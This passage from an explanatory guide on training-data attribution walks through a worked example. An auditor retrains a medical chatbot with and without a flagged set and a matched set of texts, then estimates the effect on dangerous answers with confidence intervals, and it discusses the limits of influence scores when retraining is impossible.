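6. Retrain without the flagged set and without a matched set, using several seeds and the same seeds for both.
7. Report the difference in the behaviour on the unused questions, with its uncertainty.

Suppose an auditor of the medical chatbot uses five seeds and draws a new matched set for each. The table shows the percentage of answers that are dangerous.

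| Seed | All data | Flagged set removed | Matched set removed | Matched minus flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| 2 | 22 | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | 19 | 10 |
| 5 | 23 | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| Average | 20 | 11 | 18 | 7 |

The five differences have a standard deviation of 3.1, so the standard error of their average is 3.1/√5, or about 1.4. For five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the average, from 3.2 to 10.8 percentage points. The auditor can report that removing the flagged set lowered the rate by 7 points more than removing similar texts did. A comparison with the full data would have given 9 points, but removing the matched texts also lowers the rate by 2 points. The flagged set isn't the only cause, because 11% of answers are still dangerous without it.

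If the interval had instead run from −2 to 3 points, and the auditor had decided in advance that only an effect of at least 5 points would matter, the result would support the claim that the set made no important difference on its own. An interval from −6 to 9 points would support neither claim. An auditor who uses retraining to test the sets chosen by several methods, and reports the largest effect, will tend to exaggerate it, so the final estimate should come from new seeds and new questions. A useful further check is to add the flagged set to data that doesn't produce the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal.

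To estimate an owner's share, the auditor would also have to remove owners' entire collections, alone and in combination, and check that the scores predict the size of the effect of each removal.

### When retraining is impossible

An auditor usually can't afford to rerun the pretraining of a large model, but influence scores can still provide leads. The auditor can also report how often the same method found a planted source in a search of similar size. The scores alone can't support claims that a set of training data caused a behaviour, that it did not matter, or that its owner deserves a certain share.

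Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the methods are closely related. In the tests by Kowal and colleagues, scores based on a trait's direction mostly correlated more strongly with one another than with ordinary influence functions. Two of these scores may therefore agree because they share errors. Agreement between a gradient method and a keyword search is stronger evidence, although both can favour a text for its wording.

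Retraining a smaller model may strengthen a lead, but the most influential examples can differ between models. Continuing training from a late checkpoint without the flagged texts tests only what those texts contribute after that point. If neither is possible, the auditor of the medical chatbot could report that twelve texts contain the dangerous advice and rank highest by two methods, but that nobody has tested whether the model would have given the advice without them.
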